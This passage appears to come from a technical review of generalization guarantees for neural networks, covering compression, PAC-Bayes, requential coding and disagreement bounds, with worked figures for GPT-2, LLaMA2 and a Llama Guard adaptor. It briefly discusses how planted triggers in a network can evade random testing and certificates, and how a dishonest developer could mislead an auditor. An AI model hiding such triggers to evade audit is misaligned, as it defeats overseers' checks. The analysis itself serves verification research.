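Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) begin to extend the question to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Calling a network's behaviour a coincidence requires knowing what a network without structure would do, so they ask when a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

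Dunbar and Aaronson study very wide networks with suitably scaled weights. They show that the outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function, the simple function applied between layers, is not linear and has an average of zero over numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, meets this condition. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, does not, because its average is about 0.4.

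By their formulas, two inputs with zero correlation have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, so a deep random network maps all inputs to increasingly similar outputs. If we subtract 0.4 from the ReLU's output to bring its average to zero, the correlation stays at zero. With this change, a starting correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer, and once the correlation is small, it shrinks by about a quarter per layer.

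Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It concerns the property that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. They don't take a position on whether the conjecture is true.

The statement needs a correction as written. There are 2^n such inputs, and each has a 2^−n chance of an all-negative output, so on average one input per network produces an all-negative output. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such output by chance, and so would have the property. V can't accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Requiring that the first n/2 outputs are never all negative would make the property rare enough.

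The outputs are only nearly independent, which is a harder problem. The remaining dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits, but for neural networks Dunbar and Aaronson's result gives only a polynomially small bound, which shrinks much more slowly as the network grows. That bound could be too large when the argument involves 2^n inputs at once, each with a chance of only 2^−n. Their result also relies on an approximation for wide networks and applies to networks before training.

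### Finding the explanation

A tester can use an explanation only if there is a way to find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version of its principle. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that receives the same random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. It would write the explanation step by step as the network trains. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

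*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that deduction is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. The paper also makes a conjecture it calls bold, that deduction can match any estimation method given a record of how training chose the weights. If that is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each program's strategies, without having them play.

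There is little evidence so far that this approach works for trained networks. In 2025, ARC described partial progress on two-layer networks whose first layer is very wide and has random weights. Training adjusts only the second layer of these networks, whereas it adjusts every layer of a modern language model. ARC believed that an explainer could learn the necessary tables of numbers during training, but it lacked an efficient way to add up the long series of terms that these tables produce.

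Even if the principle is true, a certificate would depend on who ran the explainer, because ARC's estimator doesn't check whether the explanation is correct. ARC argues that this is acceptable because the accuracy guarantee also covers the explainer, on average over the random choices made in training. That reassures a developer who runs both procedures. But an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights and an explanation has no such guarantee, and a dishonest developer could supply a false explanation.

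An estimator that verified the explanation would need more time. ARC's version of the principle for this case multiplies the time limit by the number of weights, which is 675 billion for Mistral Large 3. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to run an estimator for that long. The auditor would instead have to observe or repeat the training run, which requires far more than black-box access.

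## Do trained networks have short descriptions?

An Occam bound is useful only if the trained network has a short enough description, and a file of weights doesn't look short. Compressing the file gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. No lower limit is known unless the network has stored random data, in which case the counting argument gives one that is almost certainly correct.

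### Networks that stored random labels

Zhang and colleagues (2017) produced such networks in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard image networks still learned the assigned label of every training photograph, but they did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network classified more than 80% of new photographs correctly.

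A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the photographs and the trained network can recover all the labels, so the network's description must almost certainly be at least about that long. With 50,000 examples, the Occam bound becomes vacuous once a description reaches about 144,000 bits, so it is vacuous for these networks. That is the correct result, because their true error is 90%.

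This experiment ruled out any theory that explains good performance only by a network's size and design. Those were the same for the true and the random labels, so such a theory would give both networks the same guarantee. An Occam bound can give them different guarantees because it depends on each network's description length. The experiment shows that training can produce a complex network, but not that the network trained on the true labels is simple. Someone still has to compress the useful networks to find out whether they are simpler.

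### Compressing image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues (2019) calculated an error bound from the compressed size of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They removed the less important weights and rounded the rest, which reduced the file from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes. They then deducted 102 kilobytes because small random changes to the weights hardly affected the results, so the code didn't have to specify the weights exactly. From the remaining 350 kilobytes, or 2.9 million bits, they certified an error rate of at most 96.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound was not vacuous, but it had no practical use.

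Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible during training. They started from random weights, let the weights move only in a limited number of random directions, and trained only how far they moved in each. A short seed for a random number generator reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so the code only has to record the distances.

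This lowered the certified error on ImageNet to 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, the certified error was 58.2%. Even a network with no training errors would need a code shorter than about 63,000 bits for the zero-error Occam bound to give 58.2% on 50,000 examples. That is less than two fifths of the bits a network needs to store random labels for the same photographs. A network trained on the true labels can therefore be much simpler than one that has memorised random labels, even though both start with the same number of weights.

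### The first language models with a certificate

Certifying a model is harder on text than on photographs because the tokens in a text are not independent. For example, the word after "Romeo and" is easy to guess. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating each document as one example. It measures a model's average loss over a document's tokens and assumes only that the documents are drawn independently.

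They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens in roughly eight million documents. Even at one bit per weight, the model would need about 15 bits per document, about five times the 2.9 bits at which an Occam bound becomes vacuous.

They therefore had to compress the model far more than that. Their method, SubLoRA, combines the random directions of the 2022 work with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. Training adjusted at most 200,000 numbers, each rounded to one of 11 or 17 values. Together, these numbers take at most about 820,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per document.

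The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The compressed model was certified to have a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, and its first choice of token was certified to be wrong at most 96.41% of the time. For GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way, the bound on the loss was 70.76 bits per token, far above the loss from random guessing.

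On held-out text, however, the ordinary model's loss was 4.35 bits and the compressed model's was 10.53. Lotfi and colleagues had shown that a language model could have a certificate, but the compressed model they certified was too poor to be useful. Its samples are strings of common words and stray punctuation, with no grammar.

They also trained larger versions, up to 849 million weights, and found slightly better certificates, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models are more compressible. This evidence is weak, because the method fixes the number of adjustable values in advance, so the code would hardly have grown with the model anyway. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence was a more informative test. The certificates got worse, and the one for the first choice of token became vacuous, so the compression depended on word order in real text.

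### Counting tokens instead of documents

OpenWebText has about a thousand times as many tokens as documents. If each token could count as an example, the same bound would allow a code about a thousand times longer. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count tokens as examples without assuming they are independent.

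A model fixed in advance has an expected loss on each token of a passage, which is its average loss over all the tokens that could come next, given the earlier ones. The actual loss may be higher or lower, but the difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier tokens were. A running total of such differences is a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the standard example, since each round is fair even if the gambler bases each bet on the earlier rounds.

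Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to stray from zero, just as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The rest of the Occam argument is unchanged, so the bound has the same form, but it now limits the average of these expected losses, and n is the number of tokens. The added term is proportional to the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate.

The thousandfold increase in n comes with a narrower guarantee. The average runs over the passages that occurred in the training text, so the guarantee covers only what would happen if someone kept those passages and drew the next token again. It doesn't cover new passages, whereas the document-level bound did cover new documents from the same source.

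Lotfi and colleagues argue that the narrower claim still requires the model to have learned something general. Many passages could continue in several ways, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only memorised the original next token would do badly if the token were drawn again and came out different. This argument is fair for open-ended passages but weaker in the middle of a famous quotation, where the new token would almost always match the original.

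They also estimated this average expected loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But a high correlation was likely, because the comparison used only four models and larger models tend to do better on nearly everything.

The new bound could certify ordinary models with no change except rounding their weights. The smallest GPT-2 had a certified loss of 7.61 bits and could still write normal text. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to about two bits per weight, Lotfi and colleagues used the 1.2-trillion-token Amber data set. They certified that the 7-billion-weight model's first choice is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. The limit was 47.9% for the 13-billion-weight model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-weight model.

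The largest model gets the worst guarantee because its code is longer. At two bits per weight, the formula adds about 0.06 to the smallest model's error and 0.20 to the largest model's. Without these additions, the largest model has the lower error. So this compressor makes a better model look more complex, but the result doesn't establish whether the model is more complex or whether a better code would be shorter.

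Lotfi and colleagues built Markov chains to check whether the certificates reflect only simple statistics, such as how often each word occurs. A Markov chain predicts the next token from counts of what followed the same few preceding tokens in the training data. The table below gives the certified losses in bits per token.

| Previous tokens used | GPT-2, rounded | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
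| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

A Markov chain that uses the four previous tokens gets a certificate worse than guessing, because its table of counts takes too many bits. GPT-2 captures the same regularities in a much shorter code. But extending GPT-2's context from four tokens to 1,024 improves its certificate by only 0.3 bits, so nearly everything the certificate guarantees could come from patterns that span a few words.

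### Short compared with what?

A description can be enormous and still be short relative to the data. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each rounded to four bits. Its description length is 2.8 × 10^11 bits, or 35 gigabytes. If it was trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens, that is 0.2 bits per token, and a simple Occam bound adds

√(0.2 × ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.26

to the training loss, as a fraction of the loss range. (The confidence term is too small to matter here.) If the model's first choice of token is wrong 40% of the time on the training data, the bound certifies an error of at most 66%.

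For the usual next-token loss, 0.26 of the range is a large amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 1% uniform guessing mixed into the model's predictions to cap the loss, the range is about 21.6 bits, so the bound adds 5.7 bits. Uniform guessing alone has a loss of 15 bits, so the certificate is not vacuous, but it is far from the model's actual performance.

The table compares the cases so far by the ratio that matters. Every row uses the simple Occam formula, though the studies sometimes used tighter versions. The last row is a safety filter from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*.

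| Network | Code length in bits | Examples | Bits per example | Added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network that stored random CIFAR-10 labels | at least 166,000 | 50,000 photographs | 3.3 | 1.07 |
| MobileNet on ImageNet | 2.9 million | 1.28 million photographs | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 with SubLoRA | at most 820,000 | 8 million documents | at most 0.1 | at most 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B at two bits | 14 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.012 | 0.06 |
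| LLaMA2-70B at two bits | 140 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Adaptor for Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 80 | 792 labelled replies | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The 80-bit adaptor and the 140-billion-bit language model have almost the same ratio, so their penalties are almost the same. The adaptor is so short because it has only one adjustable number for each of the base model's 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, and a single scaling factor for all of them takes another 16. A separate factor for each layer would have brought the total to 576 bits.

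On those 792 examples, from the Egida benchmark, the certified error was 38.2% and the measured error on test examples was 14.3%. On the BeaverTails benchmark, which has 300,567 examples, a slightly larger adaptor for the same model had a certified error of 20.0% and a measured error of 18.2%. This is the closest match between certified and measured error among the language-model results here. Ordinary LoRA adaptors made fewer mistakes, with a test error of 14.0% for this model on BeaverTails, but their codes were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long and all their certificates were vacuous.

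These figures show that a change described in 80 bits can adapt a capable model to a new set of safety rules. A description of the whole safety filter would also have to include the 8-billion-weight base model, which would take about 32 billion bits at four bits per weight. BeaverTails came out in 2023, before the base models did, so its certificates hold only if the developers of those models did not train on it.

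Large language models probably can't be short in absolute terms, because they store facts that no general rule can predict, such as people's dates of birth. A model that stored a billion unrelated facts of 20 bits each would need about 20 billion bits for those alone, however good the compressor. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale when they trained GPT-2 models on number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and, separately, on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to recall the random sequences far sooner than the ones that followed a formula.

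A ratio of 0.2 bits per token is also much too high for a safety certificate. Reducing the added term from 0.26 to 0.001 would require either about 10^17 tokens, roughly 70,000 times the 70-billion-weight model's training data, or a code about 70,000 times shorter, around four million bits. The facts stored in the model make such a short code very unlikely.

### Why the weights overstate the complexity

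The rounding methods assign a fixed number of bits to every weight, whether or not training put any information into it. For example, an untrained network with a billion random weights takes up 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, and ordinary compression programs cannot make the file much smaller. But a short program and a seed reproduce every weight exactly, so the network's true complexity may be only a few thousand bits.

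Suppose that someone trains this network on ten sentences. All the weights might change, and the file would look as random as before. A shorter description would be the seed, the training program and the ten sentences, since anyone could use them to rerun the training. *Requential Coding* uses a similar example to argue that a code should measure the information that entered a network during training, not the final weights. Rounding can't do this because it needs at least one bit for every weight it keeps. A network with twice as many weights gets a code twice as long, even if it learned the same thing.

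The number of bits per weight matters most when developers increase model size and training data together. For a given computing budget, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal training. At four bits per weight, the ratio is then 0.2 bits per token for a model of any size, as in the worked example.

Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied this regime in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They used four-bit rounding, but replaced the simple formula with one that takes account of how much the loss actually varies from token to token. Azuma's inequality allows for the full range of the loss at every step, although the most extreme losses are rare. With C for the description length per token in natural units (K ln 2 / n, plus a tiny confidence term), the new bound is

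loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ depends on the variation in the loss. At four bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.139. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the terms without Σ come to about 2.9 bits per token.

Finzi and colleagues found that larger models have less variation in their losses and are less affected by rounding, so the guarantees for them improve. But at a fixed four bits per weight, C never falls, and the gap can't shrink to zero. They suggested that the real information per weight falls as models grow, but they estimated it with a rule of thumb that doesn't correspond to any code someone could use to rebuild the model.

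### A code made from the model's own text

The obvious way to describe a network by its training is to send the training data. In prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender compresses the first batch of data using the model's predictions. Both then train on that batch and move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the trained model. The total length is the sum of the model's losses on each batch before training on it, so data that the model predicts well take fewer bits.

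Most of the bits in a prequential code record details that don't matter. Even a perfect model can't predict which of several equally good words an author chose, so the code has to record each choice, though the model would probably have learned much the same from a different sample of similar text.

*Requential Coding* removes this cost by letting the model write its own training text. A second model, the teacher, trains on real data and selects what the first model, the student, should learn from. Each round has four steps:

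1. The student generates a long numbered list of candidate batches, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
3. The sender records the number of that candidate.
4. The student trains on it, and the next round begins.

The receiver has the same student and the same seed, so the recorded numbers are enough to regenerate every batch and repeat the training. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. If Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a batch x, each recorded number takes about

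KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

bits, plus a small overhead. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree.

A coin example shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the student assigns heads a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 60%. Sending a particular series of 1,000 tosses from the teacher's coin takes about 971 bits, even with the best code. But the student only needs some series that is typical of the teacher's coin, so the code only has to account for the difference between the two probabilities. The divergence for 1,000 tosses is 29 bits, and the overhead brings the expected length to at most about 44 bits.

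Requential coding took less than four bits per weight in tests on three models with about 100 million weights, two trained on text and one on small images. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed file, which uses 32 bits per weight. For compute-optimal language models, requential coding needs about one bit per weight. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would reduce the terms without Σ in the bound of Finzi and colleagues from 2.9 bits per token to about 0.9.

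The code also reverses the earlier finding that larger models look more complex. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even when they had about a hundred times as many weights. The same was true of groups of up to eight models that average their predictions. Part of the reason is that the receiver does more computing when it runs a larger student, so a code that used more computing might shorten the descriptions of smaller models too.

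In the compute-optimal regime, the code grew more slowly than the number of weights, and the guarantee improved as models got larger. For models that predict text one character at a time, the certified gap between training loss and expected loss fell to about 0.38 bits per character at 247 million weights, where guessing would give a loss of 6.6 bits per character. *Requential Coding* extrapolates that the gap would eventually vanish. The trend comes from a line fitted to the five largest models tested, the largest of which had about a billion weights, so applying it to a model with hundreds of billions is still a guess.

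Nobody has written out one of these short codes. To find a suitable candidate, the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidates. That is about half a billion for the coin, but something like 2^26,000 per training step for a language model of 100 million weights at one bit per weight. The experiments instead drew each batch directly from the teacher and calculated how long the code would have been. This is enough for an Occam bound, which requires only that a short code exist. A sender could make the search feasible by dividing each batch into small blocks, but the code would be longer.

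The certificate covers only the student, so a developer who wants to use this method on an existing model must train a student to imitate it. The student's loss is close to the teacher's, but whether the student's guarantee implies anything about the teacher is a separate question.

Requential coding also helps explain why Zhang's random labels are a poor guide to language models. Zhang's networks could store random labels because they trained on the same ones many times. When a model trained on 5 billion tokens of random text only once, its code stayed very short, because nothing in the text could improve its predictions of what came next. Ordinary text produced the longest code, and images came in between. In another experiment, a language model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, and its best guarantee came after about one pass. After that, the training loss kept falling,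 but the code grew fast enough to outweigh the improvement.

### When complexity rises and then falls

Some networks memorise their data first and find a simple rule much later. Researchers call this grokking, and they usually study it in small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders. For example, a network might have to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. A table of unrelated answers to all 12,769 possible questions would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule fits in one line of code. The network soon answers all its training questions correctly but fails on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new questions rises sharply.

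DeMoss and colleagues (2024) measured complexity throughout this process in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They simplified each network's weights as far as possible without raising its loss beyond a set tolerance, then compressed them. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. Complexity rose while the network memorised the answers and fell when it began to answer new questions correctly. Networks trained without regularisation, a penalty on large or complicated weights, stayed complex and never learned the rule.

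The network has the same number of weights before and after the change, and its error on the training questions is zero both times. Only the description length differs, and it differs in the direction the Occam bound requires. A bound computed from the full-length weights would be the same for both networks. This is the clearest evidence that a trained network can have a much shorter description than its file size suggests, and that the shorter description goes with better performance on new data.

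But these are tiny networks, and each task has one exact rule behind it. Language has many rules and a great many facts that follow from none of them, so a large language model may never have a comparable collapse in complexity. Requential coding couldn't detect one anyway, because its code records everything the student received during training and only gets longer, even if the student later forgets most of what it memorised.

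## Can a guarantee do without a short description?

A developer who compresses a network, or trains a student network to imitate it, gets a certificate for the resulting network. But people usually use the original, which may have no short description. Several newer bounds try to cover networks without one, and each requires something else in its place.

### Weights that don't have to be exact

A PAC-Bayes bound counts only the precision that matters, while an Occam bound counts every bit in the code, even if changing the last digits of a weight would make no difference. Suppose a developer treats all values of a weight between −1 and 1 as equally likely before training, and any value between 0.50 and 0.75 works equally well after training. That range is one eighth of the original, so the weight adds 3 bits to the PAC-Bayes count, whether the file stores it in 16 bits or 32. If every value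 from −1 to 1 works equally well, the weight adds no bits.

In general, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over networks, before seeing the training data. After training, they choose a second distribution, Q, spread over the networks they find acceptable. With confidence 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the true error and the training error, averaged over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. If Q contains a single network with prior weight 2^(−K), the divergence is K, which gives the Occam bound again apart from a small logarithmic term.

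*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave a nonvacuous bound of this kind for a network with far more weights than training examples. The network had about 471,000 weights and learned from 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The divergence was about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. Dziugaite and Roy certified an average error of at most 16.1%, and the measured average on test images was 3.4%. The bound was vacuous for random labels, which no network can predict better than chance on new images.

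The certificate covers a network that draws fresh weights from Q for every input, not the ordinary trained network, which had a test error of 1.8%. An average error of 16.1% implies that at most half of the networks in Q have an error above 32.2%, but it doesn't show whether a particular network is one of them.

Later bounds of this kind are much tighter, partly because developers now base the prior on some of the data. *Bound to Disagree* first trained an image network on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and centred the prior on the result. It then used the remaining photographs both for further training and to compute the bound. The certified average error was 14.0%, and the measured average error was 11.3%. The divergence was only about 2.3 bits, so the second stage hardly changed the network, and the remaining photographs served mainly as a held-out test.

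### Certifying a stand-in

The main proposal in *Bound to Disagree* is to certify a simpler network h and then measure how often the original network f gives a different answer. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + D,

where D is an upper limit on how often f and h disagree. To find D, the developer runs both networks on m fresh inputs, counts the disagreements, and applies Clopper and Pearson's formula as if each disagreement were a failure. This step needs no labels, because it doesn't matter which network is right. If the bound on R(h) and the limit D each hold with confidence 1 − δ, the result holds with confidence at least 1 − 2δ.

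Besides compression and PAC-Bayes, one way to certify the stand-in itself is to train it on only a few of the training examples. Naming 1,000 examples out of 36,000 takes about 6,600 bits, and anyone who has the examples can then repeat the training. Another way is to train the stand-in on a random part of the labelled data and test it on the rest, which works even if the original trained on all of it.

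The table gives the resulting limits on the original network's error, with 99% confidence.

| How the stand-in gets its certificate | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Naming the examples it learned from (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Original network's measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

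An older bound, based on the size of the original network's weights, gave a limit of 3.8 × 10^21 percent for CIFAR-10, so all of these are far tighter. Much of the remaining gap comes from the disagreement. The compressed stand-in for CIFAR-10 had a certified error of 20.15%, and D added another 15 percentage points. This stand-in was an adaptor of about 30 bytes on top of a network already trained on half of the data.

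The best result in both columns comes from testing the stand-in on held-out data, and testing the original that way would do better. If the original got four of 70 labelled photographs wrong, Clopper and Pearson's formula would certify an error of at most 15.7% with the same confidence. The disagreement test for CIFAR-10 used about 9,000 unlabelled photographs. A stand-in therefore makes sense only when fresh labels are very expensive, for instance if each one requires a biopsy.

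The same method can compare two networks when neither has a certificate. *Bound to Disagree* applies it to two language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative, comparing each with a copy whose weights are rounded to four bits. In the best cases, the limit on disagreement was about 2%. A developer who had tested the original could therefore be highly confident that the rounded copy's error was at most about two percentage points higher.

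Like any random test, a disagreement test can miss a rare trigger. The method also doesn't cover models that write text, an extension *Bound to Disagree* leaves to future work.

### Counting features instead of weights

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes measuring the complexity of a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the paper's experiments, the autoencoder kept the 64 strongest features each time.

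Their bound assumes that a pool of P features, out of m in the dictionary, is enough for nearly all inputs. If a share η of inputs needs a feature from outside the pool, then

loss ≤ L̂ + ε + ηB + B √((P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)),

plus a small term for sampling error in ε. Here L̂ is the measured loss when the model has to work with features from the pool, ε is the average change in loss from using the autoencoder at all, B is the largest possible loss, e is about 2.718 and N is the number of test sequences.

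For the smallest GPT-2, with 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound was 14.86 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The measured loss accounts for 7.35 bits of the bound and the complexity term for 6.96. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

The complexity term comes mostly from a loose formula. The pool for GPT-2 contained 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so choosing it meant leaving out only 186. Counting the possible choices exactly reduces the term from 6.96 bits to about 1.5. The expression P ln(em/P) is a good approximation for small pools, but it is largest when the pool contains the whole dictionary and only one choice is possible. Gemma's complexity term is smaller because its dictionary has only 16,384 features, a number chosen by the people who trained the autoencoder. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say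 Gemma's certificate is better because larger models are more compressible, but these figures don't establish that.

The model and the autoencoder are also fixed before anyone draws the test sequences, so this is a held-out test with extra terms. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that a direct test gives a tighter bound. On the same sequences, it would add only about 0.08 bits to the model's measured loss. They defend their own bound by saying that it explains the model's performance in terms of its structure. But a model that had memorised its training text would get the same complexity term if it used the same number of features, so the term can't explain why one model does well on new text and another doesn't.

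### Counting examples instead of bits

*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) proves a bound that holds for networks of any size and depends only on how the data are distributed. The training procedure must be deterministic and ignore the order of the examples. Anyone who knows how often each example occurs in the training set can then rerun the procedure and obtain the model, so a description of those counts replaces a code for the weights.

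The description is short if the training set contains few different examples. Suzuki and Wang limit their number with Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a parameter α between 0 and 1,

H_α = ln(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α),

where Q(z) is the probability of example z. The expected number of different examples among n is at most

κ = n^α × e^((1 − α) H_α),

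and the bound uses whichever α makes κ smallest. Leaving out the smaller terms, the true error is at most the training error plus √(3κ ln n / (2n)).

Suppose only 1,000 different examples exist, all equally likely, and a training set contains 50,000 draws. Each example then occurs about 50 times, so a model that memorised them would make almost no mistakes. With every term included, the bound still adds 0.72 to the training error at 95% confidence, and it becomes vacuous when κ exceeds about 2,260. Nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs are different from each other, so the bound is vacuous for them, and for long passages of text.

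Suzuki and Wang use their result to explain why networks trained on random labels do badly on new data. Giving each photograph a random label from ten classes multiplies both the number of possible examples and the amount of data the theorem requires by ten. The calculation is correct, but for photographs the bound is already vacuous with the true labels, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. They also prove that learning can require about as many examples as the exponential of the entropy, so the bound is hard to tighten without assuming something about the model or the rule behind the labels.

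The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, or its popular variant Adam. These are the usual ways to train large networks, and Suzuki and Wang leave them to future work.

### A preference for simple functions

Some researchers argue that nobody needs to compress each network, because training strongly tends to find simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) tested this idea in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They gave a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs random weights billions of times and recorded which function it computed each time.

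Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, even billions of draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequent ones were highly compressible. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the functions stochastic gradient descent found most often were mostly the ones that random weights would produce most often among all functions that fit the training data.

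Valle-Pérez and colleagues used random networks' bias towards simple functions to derive a PAC-Bayes bound. If a fraction 2^(−K) of random networks fits all the training labels, the average error of those networks has nearly the same bound as the error of a K-bit model with no training errors. With K = 10,000 and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 14%. Such a fraction is too small to measure by sampling, so they estimated it with an approximation for very wide networks.

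Even if the share were known exactly, the result would be an average over many networks. An average error of about 14% could mean that one network in seven is always wrong and the others are always right. The bound also applies only to networks drawn in the stated way. A network with a planted trigger doesn't come from ordinary training, so what ordinary training usually produces is no evidence about it. Certifying a particular network requires some measurement of that network.

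The size of its weights is one such measurement, and developers often use weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves that small weights and short programs are closely related. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can run any program. Each weight must be a multiple of some fixed step. Let W be the smallest total size of the weights, counted in steps, of any such network that computes a given function. As the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows, W gets ever closer, in ratio, to

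K / log₂ K.

The proof first turns a network into a program by listing the positions and values of the non-zero weights. Each position takes about log₂ W bits, so a network with small weights has a short description. The proof then turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large table and adding a small circuit that reads the table and runs the program.

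The two sides can differ greatly at realistic sizes. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a total of about 50,000 steps, but the table in the proof needs about 375,000. The theorem also describes the smallest-weight network that computes a function, while training may stop at one that computes the same function with much larger weights.

Musat derives an Occam bound from the size of a network's own weights but doesn't calculate the value of a constant in it, so a developer can't yet get a number from it. The bound also applies only to networks that eventually stop on every input, which can be impossible to check for a network that can run any program.

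Musat also looked for the preference for simplicity that Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found in random networks, with partly negative results. As looped networks with independently drawn random weights grow, either almost none have a small total weight or almost none ever produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case still favours simple programs.

### When the training sample misleads every bound

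*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that a network can do well on new data even though uniform convergence bounds must fail for it. These bounds guarantee a small gap between sample error and true error for all the networks that a training procedure is likely to produce.

In the paper's simplest example, each input has a short part that determines its label and a long part that is pure noise. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. The classifier learns the short part, but its other weights store the noise from the training examples. This does almost no harm on new inputs, because their noise has almost nothing in common with the stored noise.

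If the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, every example clashes with the stored noise and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed set was exactly as likely to occur as the original. The classifier therefore has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on a typical sample. A bound that covers this classifier on typical samples must allow a gap of nearly 100% between the two errors, which makes it vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter observed similar behaviour in a neural network that had learned to tell apart points on two nested spheres.

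The same argument applies to the Occam bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the bound's margin also limits how far a model's error on a sample can exceed its true error. If the classifier had a code much shorter than 2.9 bits per training example, its error on the reversed set would violate that limit. The classifier must therefore have a long code, most of which describes useless noise.

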